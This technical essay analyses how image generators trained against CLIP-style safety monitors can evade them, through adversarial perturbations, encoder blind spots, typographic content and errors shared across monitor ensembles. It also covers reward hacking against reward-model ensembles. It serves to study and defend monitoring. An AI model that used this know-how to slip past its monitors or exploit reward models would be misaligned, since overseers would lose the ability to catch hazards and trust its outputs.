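A generator can also combine ordinary objects in ways that are rare in photographs, such as an ironing board across a bathtub. Robust fine-tuning makes CLIP much worse at recognizing unusual pictures. The table below gives accuracy in percent, with no attack, from *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). *Double Visual Defense* also presents ΔCLIP, an encoder trained adversarially on web-scale data from the start. ImageNet-A contains unmodified photographs that are hard to classify, and ObjectNet shows household objects in odd positions and from odd angles.

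| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 70.8 | 68.9 |
| FARE² | 74.5 | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| FARE⁴ | 70.8 | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| TeCoA² | 80.1 | 32.5 | 47.6 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 74.9 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 46.1 | 63.3 |

FARE⁴ loses 4.7 points on ImageNet and 47.1 on ImageNet-A. ΔCLIP loses much less, but it is larger than the other models and was trained on different data. An ordinary CLIP model trained on another web dataset also scored only 46.5% on ImageNet-A, so ΔCLIP's remaining gap may have little to do with robustness.

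ImageNet-A contains only photographs that standard classifiers got wrong, with less than 15% confidence in the right answer. People still recognize about 90% of them. A developer who discards every scene that a monitor flags applies much the same filter, leaving scenes that are hard for the monitor to classify. FARE⁴ scores only 23.7% on ImageNet-A, which suggests that a robust encoder might also do poorly on those scenes, although ImageNet-A was filtered with a different model.

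Jia and colleagues searched for text prompts whose generated pictures a classifier would get wrong. The pictures often had fog, odd colours or animals in clothes. On a set of these pictures with ten kinds of animal, ordinary CLIP was right only 38.25% of the time. The team used a CLIP score instead of human judges to check that the pictures still showed the right animal, so people might also find some of them unclear. The team tested all the models on the same pictures, so the results don't show how often a generator could fool a robust encoder by searching directly against it.

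### Differences the encoder barely represents

Some evasion requires no trick, because the encoder gives nearly the same embedding to a safe scene and a hazardous one. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for this kind of confusion by collecting pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.95 under CLIP but below 0.6 under DINOv2, which learned from images alone. People could easily tell the images in a pair apart. The images differed in nine typical ways, including the direction an animal faces, the number of objects, and the position of one object relative to another.

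The study then tested ten CLIP-style models on 15 pairs of each type. A model had to match both images in a pair to their captions, so guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. OpenAI's CLIP, in the ViT-L/14 version that FARE starts from, matched 19.3% overall and 13.3% of the pairs that differed in position. No model, even one with five billion parameters, matched more than 33.3% of the position pairs. Larger models did better on colour and on the state of an object, where the best score was 73.3%. With only 15 pairs per type, one pair changes a score by almost 7 points, but scores near or below guessing level in so many models are unlikely to be bad luck.

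For the household monitor, these results suggest that a larger encoder could learn to tell a lit stove from an unlit one. They give less reason to expect that it could tell papers on the burner from papers on the shelf above it, and many household hazards depend on where objects are relative to each other.

Robust training does not help when the original encoder maps a safe scene x₁ and a hazardous scene x₂ to the same vector. A FARE encoder with zero loss maps them to the same vector too. TeCoA could in principle separate them, but only if the difference mattered for one of its ImageNet labels.

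Two images whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.95 could still differ noticeably in their similarity to some descriptions. For vectors of length 1, a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2 · 0.95), or about 0.32. A classifier trained on labelled examples might detect the difference even where comparison with a stored phrase misses it, but the operator would have to know about the blind spot before collecting those examples.

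### Why a larger radius is no cure

If a radius of 4/255 is too small to cover a second lamp, a developer might consider training at 26/255. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why this would create a new problem. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the content stays the same. It is too invariant if its answer stays the same when the content changes. For each image x, they define the smallest change that gives it a different true label:

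ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : o(x + Δ) ≠ o(x) }

Changes that make the image unrecognizable are excluded. A classifier trained at a radius below ε* can still react to larger harmless changes, while training at a radius above ε* penalizes it for reacting to a change that matters.

Suppose a cream curtain has pixel values of 0.85 and the wall behind it 0.80. If the end of the curtain moves along the wall from a safe distance to the edge of the burner, no pixel changes by more than 0.05. A radius of 0.1, which is large enough to cover the second lamp, also covers the moved curtain. An encoder trained at that radius would learn to give the same embedding to the safe kitchen and the dangerous one.

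Measuring the overall length of the perturbation doesn't solve this. Brightening a full-size image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of length 38.8. Painting a small knife out of the picture, by changing 400 pixels by 0.5 in each of their three colour values, gives a length of 17.3. Any radius large enough to include the harmless brightening therefore also includes the removal of the knife.

A better measure of distance would have to rank every harmless change as smaller than every change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task. With a perfect measure, one could label every new scene correctly by checking whether it is closer to a single stored safe scene or a single stored hazardous one, and would no longer need the monitor.

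They also showed the problem in a certified classifier of handwritten digits, which had a proven accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4. They altered 100 digits within that radius, trying to turn each into a different digit. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the altered digits, but people read many of them differently, and the classifier agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with people on just 12%. Models trained at larger radii did worse on this test, and every robust model did worse than an undefended one.

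A radius of 0.4 is about 25 times FARE⁴'s radius of 4/255, and few changes that small could move a curtain in an image. Excessive invariance is therefore probably a minor problem for current robust encoders. It mainly limits how much a developer can gain by raising the radius. That limit may be close, since Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that made a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain.

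### Perceptual distance and unforeseen attacks

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the radius in pixel values with one in an approximate measure of human perception. Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS, which runs two images through a neural network and compares the activity in its inner layers. If φ(x) collects those activities in one long vector, the distance is

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖

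Training then uses the usual min-max objective, with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε as the limit on the altered image x̃. To test the distance measure, participants viewed pairs of original and altered images for one second each and said whether they were different. Across several types of attack, the share of people who saw a difference had a correlation of 0.94 with the LPIPS distance.

The table gives the classifiers' percent accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The "all five" column counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstood all five types of attack on it. Perceptual training used none of these attacks. The last column gives accuracy under an attack designed for perceptual distance.

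| Training | Clean | Pixel limit | Bending | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pixel limit (‖δ‖∞) | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training covers a much wider range of changes but lowers clean accuracy by another 9 points. It would be a sensible choice against small shifts of light, colour and geometry, but with 2.4% accuracy under the strongest attack, the classifier is far from robust even to the changes it trained on. The method also starts from a reference image and covers only changes that people would barely notice. A poster above the stove or a rearranged kitchen is easy to see and lies outside the perceptual radius.

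A developer can at least avoid overestimating a defense by testing it against changes it was not trained on. Kang, Sun and colleagues built a set of such tests, including four new attacks, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), and found that the defenses of the time offered little robustness to them. The same caution seems to apply to robust versions of CLIP, since Jia and colleagues conclude that these often fail to generalize across types of attack and across tasks.

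### What robust encoders do make harder

Even if robust encoders don't stop changes of content, their defenders can still claim a benefit. When a monitor uses ordinary CLIP, a generator can evade it with noise that nobody can see. A robust encoder largely prevents this, so a large shift in the embedding tends to require a change that people can see.

Suppose an encoder's embeddings have length 1, and changing an image by at most ε never moves its embedding by more than r. A larger change can be split into steps of size ε, so moving the embedding by D takes at least D/r steps. For the kitchen's similarity to the hazard phrase to fall from 0.96 to the threshold of 0.8, its embedding has to move by at least 0.36. With r = 0.1 and ε = 4/255, three steps move it by at most 0.3, so at least one pixel value has to change by more than 12 levels. Real robust encoders satisfy the assumption only approximately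 and only around images similar to their training data. The calculation also gives only a minimum size for the change, and a change larger than that can leave the hazard in place, as the second lamp does when it changes the image by 25 levels.

Feature inversion provides more direct evidence. When Croce and colleagues reconstructed a photograph from its embedding, they got a recognizable picture only with a robust encoder. The search didn't have to stay close to a reference image, so the result also applies to unrestricted changes. Tramèr and colleagues mention a related finding by other researchers that in robust models, it is hard to find two images of different things that produce nearly the same output just before the final decision.

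But matching a whole embedding is a much stricter task than evading an alarm. Feature inversion has to match hundreds of entries at once, and in a robust encoder apparently only a picture with the right content can do that. Evasion only has to bring one similarity below 0.8, and a vast range of embeddings meet that condition. Some of those embeddings may belong to pictures that show papers beside a lit stove.

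In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang and colleagues ran an ordinary norm-bounded attack on a version of LLaVA with adversarial training in both the image encoder and the full model. The perturbations began to form visible writing, although the attack was not designed to produce words. Invisible noise no longer worked well, and the optimization produced a typographic attack instead. The defense made the attack visible but left the model vulnerable to writing in images.

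### The evidence-ladder study

In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (October 2026) tested whether attacks on robust encoders put recognizable content into an image. They perturbed photographs to raise their similarity to the name of another object, the target, and then used an independent, ordinary image classifier to measure evidence of the target. Their measure is the rise in the classifier's score for the target, relative to the other labels, minus the average rise for 16 randomly chosen labels. Blending photographs half and half with a real picture of the target gave a reference level of 5.37.

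The table covers six encoders, with 300 trials for each encoder and radius. PMG and TRADES are two more versions of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning, and SigLIP is a separate model, similar to CLIP, without that training. The similarity column gives the attacked encoder's own score at the largest radius, and the last column shows how often the target was among the judge's top five answers.

| Encoder | Similarity, 64/255 | Evidence, 4/255 | Evidence, 16/255 | Evidence, 64/255 | In top five, 64/255 |
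|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

At the two larger radii, attacks on robust encoders left far more evidence of the target than attacks on the other two, which supports the claim that robust encoders respond to content. But even when the attack could change every pixel value by a quarter of the full range, the target was missing from the judge's top five in almost three quarters of the trials. A robust encoder's score can evidently rise a good deal even when another model does not recognize the target.

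No encoder reached the reference level set by the half-and-half blend. TeCoA came closest, with 5.24 in a separate run. Yang and Zhou measured the blend again on other images and got 4.65, which TeCoA and PMG would have exceeded. They therefore leave open whether the attacks really recover the target.

In a first study of CLIP, FARE and TeCoA, ranking the encoders by similarity after the attack gave the exact reverse of ranking them by independent evidence. Before adding three more encoders, Yang and Zhou predicted that this pattern would continue, but the correlation across all six was 0.03, because SigLIP had both the lowest similarity and the least evidence. Within a single robust encoder, images with a larger rise in similarity tended to show more evidence, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.51. Ordinary CLIP showed no such link. An operator therefore can't tell which of two encoders responds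 more to real content by comparing how far an attack moves their scores.

The study has several limitations as evidence about monitors. A classifier judged the images, and no people looked at them. The encoders were already trained and differed in more than their robust training, and Yang and Zhou could not confirm the radius used to train their copy of FARE. Their attacks also tried to add a concept to an image, while evasion requires hiding one that remains in the picture. Hiding could be easier because the image doesn't have to resemble anything in particular.

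### What an auditor gains from a visible change

In unrestricted evasion, a person can see the hazard whichever encoder the monitor uses, but a robust encoder makes it more likely that the cause of the low score is visible too. Suppose an auditor finds that the monitor passed a kitchen with papers beside a lit stove. If the monitor uses ordinary CLIP, an invisible texture on the wall could have caused the low score. With a robust encoder, the auditor can look for the cause by removing objects one at a time, rendering the scene again, and checking whether the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags the scene once a poster is removed, the operator can search all the other scenes for posters.

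Inversion could also help before anything has gone wrong. Croce and colleagues used robust encoders to generate pictures from captions as well as from photographs, so an auditor could generate a picture from the monitor's description of a hazard. If the picture for "papers beside a lit stove" shows flames but no papers, the monitor probably relies on the flames.

The auditor still has to find a missed scene, and a visible change may not stand out. Posters are normal in kitchens, and there is no earlier version of the scene without one to compare against. In the household example, the monitor passed 892 scenes, 10 of them with a flaw, so a random check of 50 has only about a 44% chance of including any of the ten. If the monitor missed a scene because its encoder barely distinguishes papers on the burner from papers on the shelf, removing other objects will not make the monitor flag the scene,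 since none of them caused the miss.

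## When several embedding models fail together

An encoder that barely distinguishes papers on a burner from papers on the shelf above it will tend to miss that hazard in every scene. A second encoder may separate the two clearly, so an operator might run several monitors on each scene, each with a different encoder. This helps only to the extent that the monitors make mistakes on different scenes. A generator that is rewarded when no monitor raises an alarm will gradually produce more of the scenes that all of them miss.

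### What independence means

Two monitors' errors are statistically independent if a miss by one doesn't change the probability of a miss by the other. Whether this holds depends on the scenes. Suppose two monitors make unrelated mistakes on most kitchens, but a poster reading "empty hallway" makes both miss. If one scene in 10,000 has such a poster, a test on a few thousand scenes will probably contain none, and the errors will seem independent. If training then puts the poster in every kitchen, both monitors will fail in all of them.

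A defense against evasion therefore needs independence under optimization. Let G₀ be the generator before training and G_A the generator after training against monitor A. Monitor B is independent of A in this sense if

P( B misses x | x is flawed and comes from G_A ) = P( B misses x | x is flawed and comes from G₀ )

Suppose monitors A and B each miss 10% of flawed scenes, and training the generator against A raises A's miss rate to 80%. If B still misses 10%, the generator has exploited weaknesses that only A has. If B now misses 60%, B shares most of those weaknesses.

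Embedding models are more likely to fail independently if they differ in architecture, training data or vendor, but none of these differences guarantees it. For example, encoders from three vendors may all have learned from web captions, and so may all poorly represent things that captions seldom mention.

### The arithmetic of joint misses

If three monitors each miss 10% of flawed scenes and their errors are independent, all three miss a given flawed scene with probability 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1, or 0.1%.

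Now suppose that one flawed scene in twenty fools all three. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other scenes. Even if those remaining errors are independent, the joint miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 · 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

which is 50 times the first figure, although no monitor has become less accurate on its own. A generator that just keeps drawing flawed scenes until one passes all three monitors needs 1,000 draws on average in the first case and 20 in the second. Independence makes evasion slower to find, but it doesn't rule it out.

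A common summary of the overlap is the effective number of members. With n members and an average correlation ρ between their errors, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The three monitors with the shared weakness have a correlation of 0.47, so they are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more monitors with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.47, or about 2.1.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors are correlated across language models that judge text. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. On 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors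 would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, practically the same as its best member's 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel did worse than its best member, with 77.7% accuracy compared to 84.2%.

Using models from different families helps only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel beat every individual judge. The formula also applies to image encoders, but their correlations could be higher or lower than those of language models.

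### Why pairwise correlations can mislead

The effective number of members uses only correlations between pairs, which do not determine how often all members fail at once. Suppose each of three monitors misses 100 of 1,000 flawed scenes, and every pair has 10 misses in common. Independent monitors would also be expected to have 10 misses in common per pair, so every correlation is zero. If the three monitors were fully independent, we would expect all of them to miss one scene. But the same pairwise correlations are possible when all three miss the same 10 scenes, or when each pair shares a different 10 and no scene is missed by all three.

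*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and finds a similar gap in practice. Chen gave 330 competition maths problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. Chen also points out that this rate limits the accuracy of any rule that selects one of the models' answers, because such a rule must fail when every answer is wrong.

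An operator should therefore count joint misses directly, which takes many labelled scenes. If no joint miss occurs in a test of 300 flawed scenes, the operator can be 95% confident only that the joint miss rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 flawed scenes without a joint miss. Either result applies only to scenes like the ones in the test.

Breaking the count down by hazard also helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) separates judges that fail together on all kinds of items from those that fail together on one vulnerable subgroup. With a joint miss rate of 1%, the missed papers might all be about burners, and a generator could learn to produce that hazard more often.

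### Rules for combining members

The operator also has to decide when the ensemble should raise an alarm. The table gives the results, in percent, for three monitors that each miss 10% of flawed scenes and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. The third column assumes that all three monitors miss the same 5% of flawed scenes, and the last assumes that their false alarms are independent.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, shared weakness | False alarms |
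|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Any member flags | 0.1 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| Majority flags | 2.8 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| All members flag | 27.1 | 19.2 | 0.01 |

The any-alarm rule catches the largest number of flawed scenes, as it did when Croce and colleagues combined a robust filter with LAION's detector. If the three monitors' false alarms are independent, the rule's false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, so it would wrongly flag about 128 of 900 sound scenes. Correlation between the false alarms would lower this rate, to 5% if all three monitors raised them on the same scenes.

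When the members' errors are independent, switching from a majority vote to the any-alarm rule cuts misses by a factor of 28. When they share the weakness, the switch cuts misses only from 5.8% to 5.0%, and false alarms still rise twentyfold. A majority vote then seems the better choice on ordinary scenes. But a generator under training has to fool only two of the three members to get past a majority vote, rather than all three, so a majority vote may no longer be the better choice once optimization starts.

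Averaging combines the monitors' scores instead of their votes. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.8 and three monitors give a hazardous kitchen 0.86, 0.84 and 0.40. Two of the three would raise an alarm, but the average is 0.70, so the ensemble does not. An evasion that drives one encoder's score very low can therefore defeat an average. Averaging can also catch a hazard that a majority vote would miss. Scores of 0.95, 0.78 and 0.76 average 0.83, although only one monitor flags the scene. The operator has to put the scores on a common scale first, since different encoders produce different ranges of similarity.

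An operator can also treat disagreement among the members as a warning. With yes-or-no votes, an operator who flags both the split decisions and the scenes that all members flag is applying the any-alarm rule. But the operator can handle the two groups differently, rejecting the scenes that all members flag and sending the split decisions to human reviewers, who would then see nearly all of the 128 false alarms.

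Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, reject this kind of rule for their ensemble because it marks many clean images as attacks. Instead, they choose a member at random for each image. This keeps the false alarm rate at the members' average, but it would leave the miss rate at 10% in the example above. The benefit is that an attacker can't predict which member they need to fool.

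### Shared errors and disagreement

Disagreement is no help when every member makes the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out why. Let r_j be the safety score that monitor j gives a scene, so that a high score means no alarm. In a simple version of their model,

r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the scene's true safety, c is an error that all J members share, and u_j is monitor j's own error. If these errors are unrelated to each other, the variance of the average score's error and the expected disagreement between members are

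Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

E[disagreement] = (J − 1) / J · Var(u)

Adding members reduces the part that comes from u but doesn't change c. Because c doesn't appear in the second formula, the members can agree almost perfectly even when their shared error is large.

Analyzing the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the monitors share. Suppose all three monitors give a kitchen a safety score of 0.9. Its true safety may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2 with a shared error of 0.7. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish them. A human inspection would provide that evidence, and so might a program that reads object positions from the simulator and measures the distance from the curtain to the burner.

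The outside evidence can also be wrong. If an inspector wrongly marks a sound kitchen as hazardous, all three monitors seem to have made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in such a check look the same as an error shared by the ensemble, and that a second check can remove this effect if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. An inspector and a distance measurement come closer to meeting this condition than two inspectors with the same training.

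They also bound how much a search can exploit the remaining error. A generator makes K candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors are no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the expected amount by which this score overstates the true quality is at most

√(2 v ln K)

where v is the variance of the average's error (they add a constant for errors that affect all K candidates equally). Suppose half of each monitor's error variance is shared. One monitor has v = 1, and an unlimited number of monitors has v = 0.5. With 32 candidates the bounds are 2.63 and 1.86. But the unlimited ensemble reaches 2.63 as well once the generator makes 1,024 candidates, because halving v only offsets squaring K. More search can thus use up the whole benefit of the larger ensemble.

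This calculation is probably optimistic for a generator under training, because the bound assumes that the errors keep the same spread throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab warn that the bound doesn't cover training in which the generator and its scores change together.

### How far perturbations transfer between encoders

Direct tests of shared weaknesses have mostly used norm-bounded perturbations. An experimenter perturbs images to fool one network and counts how often the same images fool another. Mahmood and colleagues did this with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet and BiT. The table gives some of their ImageNet results for perturbations with a radius of about 16/255, on 1,000 images that both networks had classified correctly.

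| Perturbed against | Tested on | Images that fooled the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer ViT-B/16 | Transformer ViT-L/16 | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50 | BiT-50 | 55.3% |
| Transformer ViT-L/16 | BiT-50 | 40.0% |
| BiT-50 | BiT-152 | 24.9% |
| BiT-50 | Transformer ViT-L/16 | 8.4% |

Adversarial perturbations transfer much less often between transformers and BiT networks than among transformers. Perturbations made against the transformer fooled BiT-50 far more often than the reverse. Architecture is still an imperfect guide to which models share weaknesses, since the two BiT networks had fewer in common with each other than BiT-50 had with a ResNet.

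An ensemble of one transformer and one BiT network is less robust than these results seem to suggest. Perturbations made against the transformer fooled it every time and the BiT network 26.3% of the time, so Mahmood and colleagues calculated that they would succeed about 63% of the time if the ensemble chose between the two networks at random. When the team attacked both networks at once, the success rate on ImageNet was 91.8%. Low transfer shows that a perturbation made against one network often fails against the other, but perturbations that fool both can still be common.

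The ensemble did much better against attackers who could only submit images and see the outputs. Under one such attack, with up to 10,000 tries per image, its accuracy on ImageNet was 32 points higher than a single model's. But a generator can make far more than 10,000 tries over a training run, and what it learns from one scene can carry over to the next.

That study tested classifiers, and the evidence for general-purpose encoders is less encouraging. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) perturbed pictures of cats and dogs against two CLIP models at a radius of 16/255, then tested the pictures on classifiers built on other encoders. Accuracy fell to 38.1% with DINOv2 and 11.0% with SWAG, which learned from loosely labeled images. Perturbations made against SWAG left DINOv2 more accurate, at 70.3%. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that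 encoders trained in different ways learn partly similar features, though they ran this comparison on only one set of images.

Variety among CLIP-style models gives even less protection. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made a single pattern of radius 12/255 that could be added to any image, and tested it on nine encoders not used to make it. The encoders came from several developers and included both transformers and convolutional networks. Averaged over eight datasets, they lost 75.6% of their clean accuracy, so an encoder that normally scores 80% would drop to about 20%. A pattern made against a single encoder caused a loss of 48.4%, while the strongest pattern drew on a pool of 64 encoders. If a generator's evasions follow the same trend, training it against more monitors could make them more likely to fool monitors it wasn't trained against.

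It is unclear how much of this also applies when an image's visible content changes. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, all ten CLIP-style models did poorly on confusing image pairs that tested the positions of objects, so an ensemble of them would probably share that weakness. But DINOv2's embeddings separated the same kind of pairs. CLIP and DINOv2 therefore differ on some visible content, even though they share a weakness to some invisible noise. An operator has to test separately for each type of evasion whether the models fail independently.

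### Do large encoders converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that encoders become more alike as they improve, which would make diversity harder to find. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), their hypothesis is that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input.

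Researchers test this by embedding the same items with two models and comparing the results. Some measures compare the overall pattern of similarities among items, and others compare each item's nearest neighbours. For example, if six of the ten nearest neighbours of a kitchen image under one model are also among its ten nearest under the other, the overlap is 0.6. In a collection of 1,000 images, chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.01.

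Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores just because of their size. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same two models get when the items are randomly mismatched. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall pattern then disappeared. The models still agreed on which items are neighbours, even when one model handled images and the other text, but they did not agree on how far apart those neighbours are.

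Researchers disagree about the correction. They often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the highest score. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting for this choice of the maximum can by itself remove the trend, so they consider it an open question whether the overall pattern converges. Other papers question what similarity between models proves. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike than trained ones, which suggests that part of the similarity comes from a shared architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar embeddings, since some of the similarity may be spurious.

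The least disputed finding, that models tend to agree on which inputs are neighbours, is also the most relevant to embedding monitors. If two encoders agree on neighbours, nearest-neighbour monitors built on them will tend to give the same labels, right or wrong. A monitor with a similarity threshold depends on distances, on which the models agree less, so two such monitors may share fewer errors. Similarity measures alone are not enough to establish this.

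Encoders that converged on an accurate picture of the world would make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could overlap more. Chen cites a study of over 350 language models in which errors became more correlated as accuracy rose. An ensemble of the best available encoders may therefore have a lower miss rate than an older ensemble but gain less protection from each member.

### Attempts to build diversity in

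Researchers have long tried to build robust defenses by combining weak ones. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Two used components chosen to complement each other, and the third combined three independent defenses. Attackers who took the whole combination into account defeated all three combinations with only small perturbations.

*ATHENA* (2020) tried variety on a larger scale by training many classifiers, each on images altered by a different transformation, and combining their answers, for example by majority vote. Its experiments suggested that two or three transformations would not stop every attacker, but that a large and varied set could make up for each member's weaknesses. An attacker who knows the set can still optimize against all of it, as He and colleagues did with smaller combinations.

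Another approach builds diversity into the training loss. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), Pang and colleagues trained several classifiers together and rewarded them for spreading their leftover probability over different wrong classes. If three classifiers all give "stove" 90%, for example, one might give the other 10% to "dishwasher", another to "refrigerator" and the third to "sink". A perturbation that pushes the first classifier towards "dishwasher" is then less likely to push the others the same way. This is of limited use to a household monitor that only decides whether a scene is hazardous, because there is only one wrong answer for each scene and all the classifiers that fail must give it.

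Apparent gains from diversity can also disappear under a stronger attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) studied ensembles that pick a member at random for each image. When all members had the same architecture and ordinary training, standard PGD found perturbations that fooled all of them. A more diverse ensemble resisted standard PGD, but under the stronger AutoAttack its accuracy fell slightly below the average robust accuracy of its members.

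The same thing happened on a larger scale to *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a defense that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024. It forms an ensemble inside a single network. The network receives several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and a small classifier reads each of several layers. The defense then combines the layers' scores as follows:

1. For each layer, subtract the highest class score, so that the layer's favourite class gets zero.
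2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, keep only the third-highest of the resulting scores, and choose the class where this is largest.

The defense is meant to stop one or two fooled layers from deciding the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported high robustness without adversarial training, and the defense ran much faster than methods that average over many noisy copies.

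*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) then tested the defense with attacks designed for it. At radius 8/255, its accuracy under AutoAttack had been 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The new attacks reduced these to 10.9% and 13.6%, on 100 test images each. The defense's randomness and combination rule had made the gradients misleading, so ordinary attacks could not find the harmful perturbations that remained. Researchers call this gradient masking. Gradient masking would probably protect a monitor even less from a generator trained by reinforcement learning, which uses the monitor's scores and doesn't need its gradients.

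The weakness of the original attack could have been detected beforehand. When Zhang and colleagues modified the network so that every image was certain to have a harmful perturbation nearby, the attack found one in only 60% of cases. This test is useful for any ensemble because it measures the attack's strength separately from the defense's. The re-evaluation's attacks also needed checking, because an earlier version had allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit until Fort discovered the bug.

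The defense had seemed credible partly because attacks without a size limit turned blank images into recognizable pictures of the target class. Robust encoders have the same property, and Croce and colleagues' inversion experiments rely on it. The re-evaluation shows that attacks can produce recognizable pictures even when a network has little robustness, so an operator shouldn't accept such pictures as a substitute for testing the model with an attack.

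### Reward-model ensembles

Language-model training is a closer parallel to a generator under optimization. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model can raise its reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models is like an ensemble of in-loop monitors because training optimizes against every member directly.

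Coste and colleagues tested such ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), they used two cautious ways of combining the members. One takes the lowest reward that any member gives. For a monitor this corresponds to taking the highest alarm score, which is the any-alarm rule. The other uses the variance between members to penalize answers on which they disagree. A monitor could do the same by adding a penalty to the average alarm:

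combined alarm = average + λ · variance

Alarm scores of 0.78, 0.40 and 0.79 are all below the threshold of 0.8. Their average is 0.66 and their variance is 0.033, so adding a variance penalty with λ = 5 raises the combined alarm to 0.82, and the scene no longer passes. But if an evasion lowers all three scores to 0.55, the variance is zero and the penalty has no effect.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this limitation matters in practice. Ensembles did better than single reward models, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of several finished answers, but some kinds of reward hacking survived because all members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalized better than those whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning seed.

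Later methods often try to make ensembles more efficient, which can make their members less diverse. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several of these methods, including one in which all members share a single network and differ only in their final layer. It cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small adjustments to the network's weights protected better against reward hacking.

Afrin and Shihab recently ran a small test of the combination rules. A weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and an ensemble of five judges chose one. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement gave 10.8%, a difference well within chance, and the best single judge reached 7.5%. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer for about 37%. Across all possible panels, five judges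 chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge, and their scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. Because the model rarely produced a correct answer, the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

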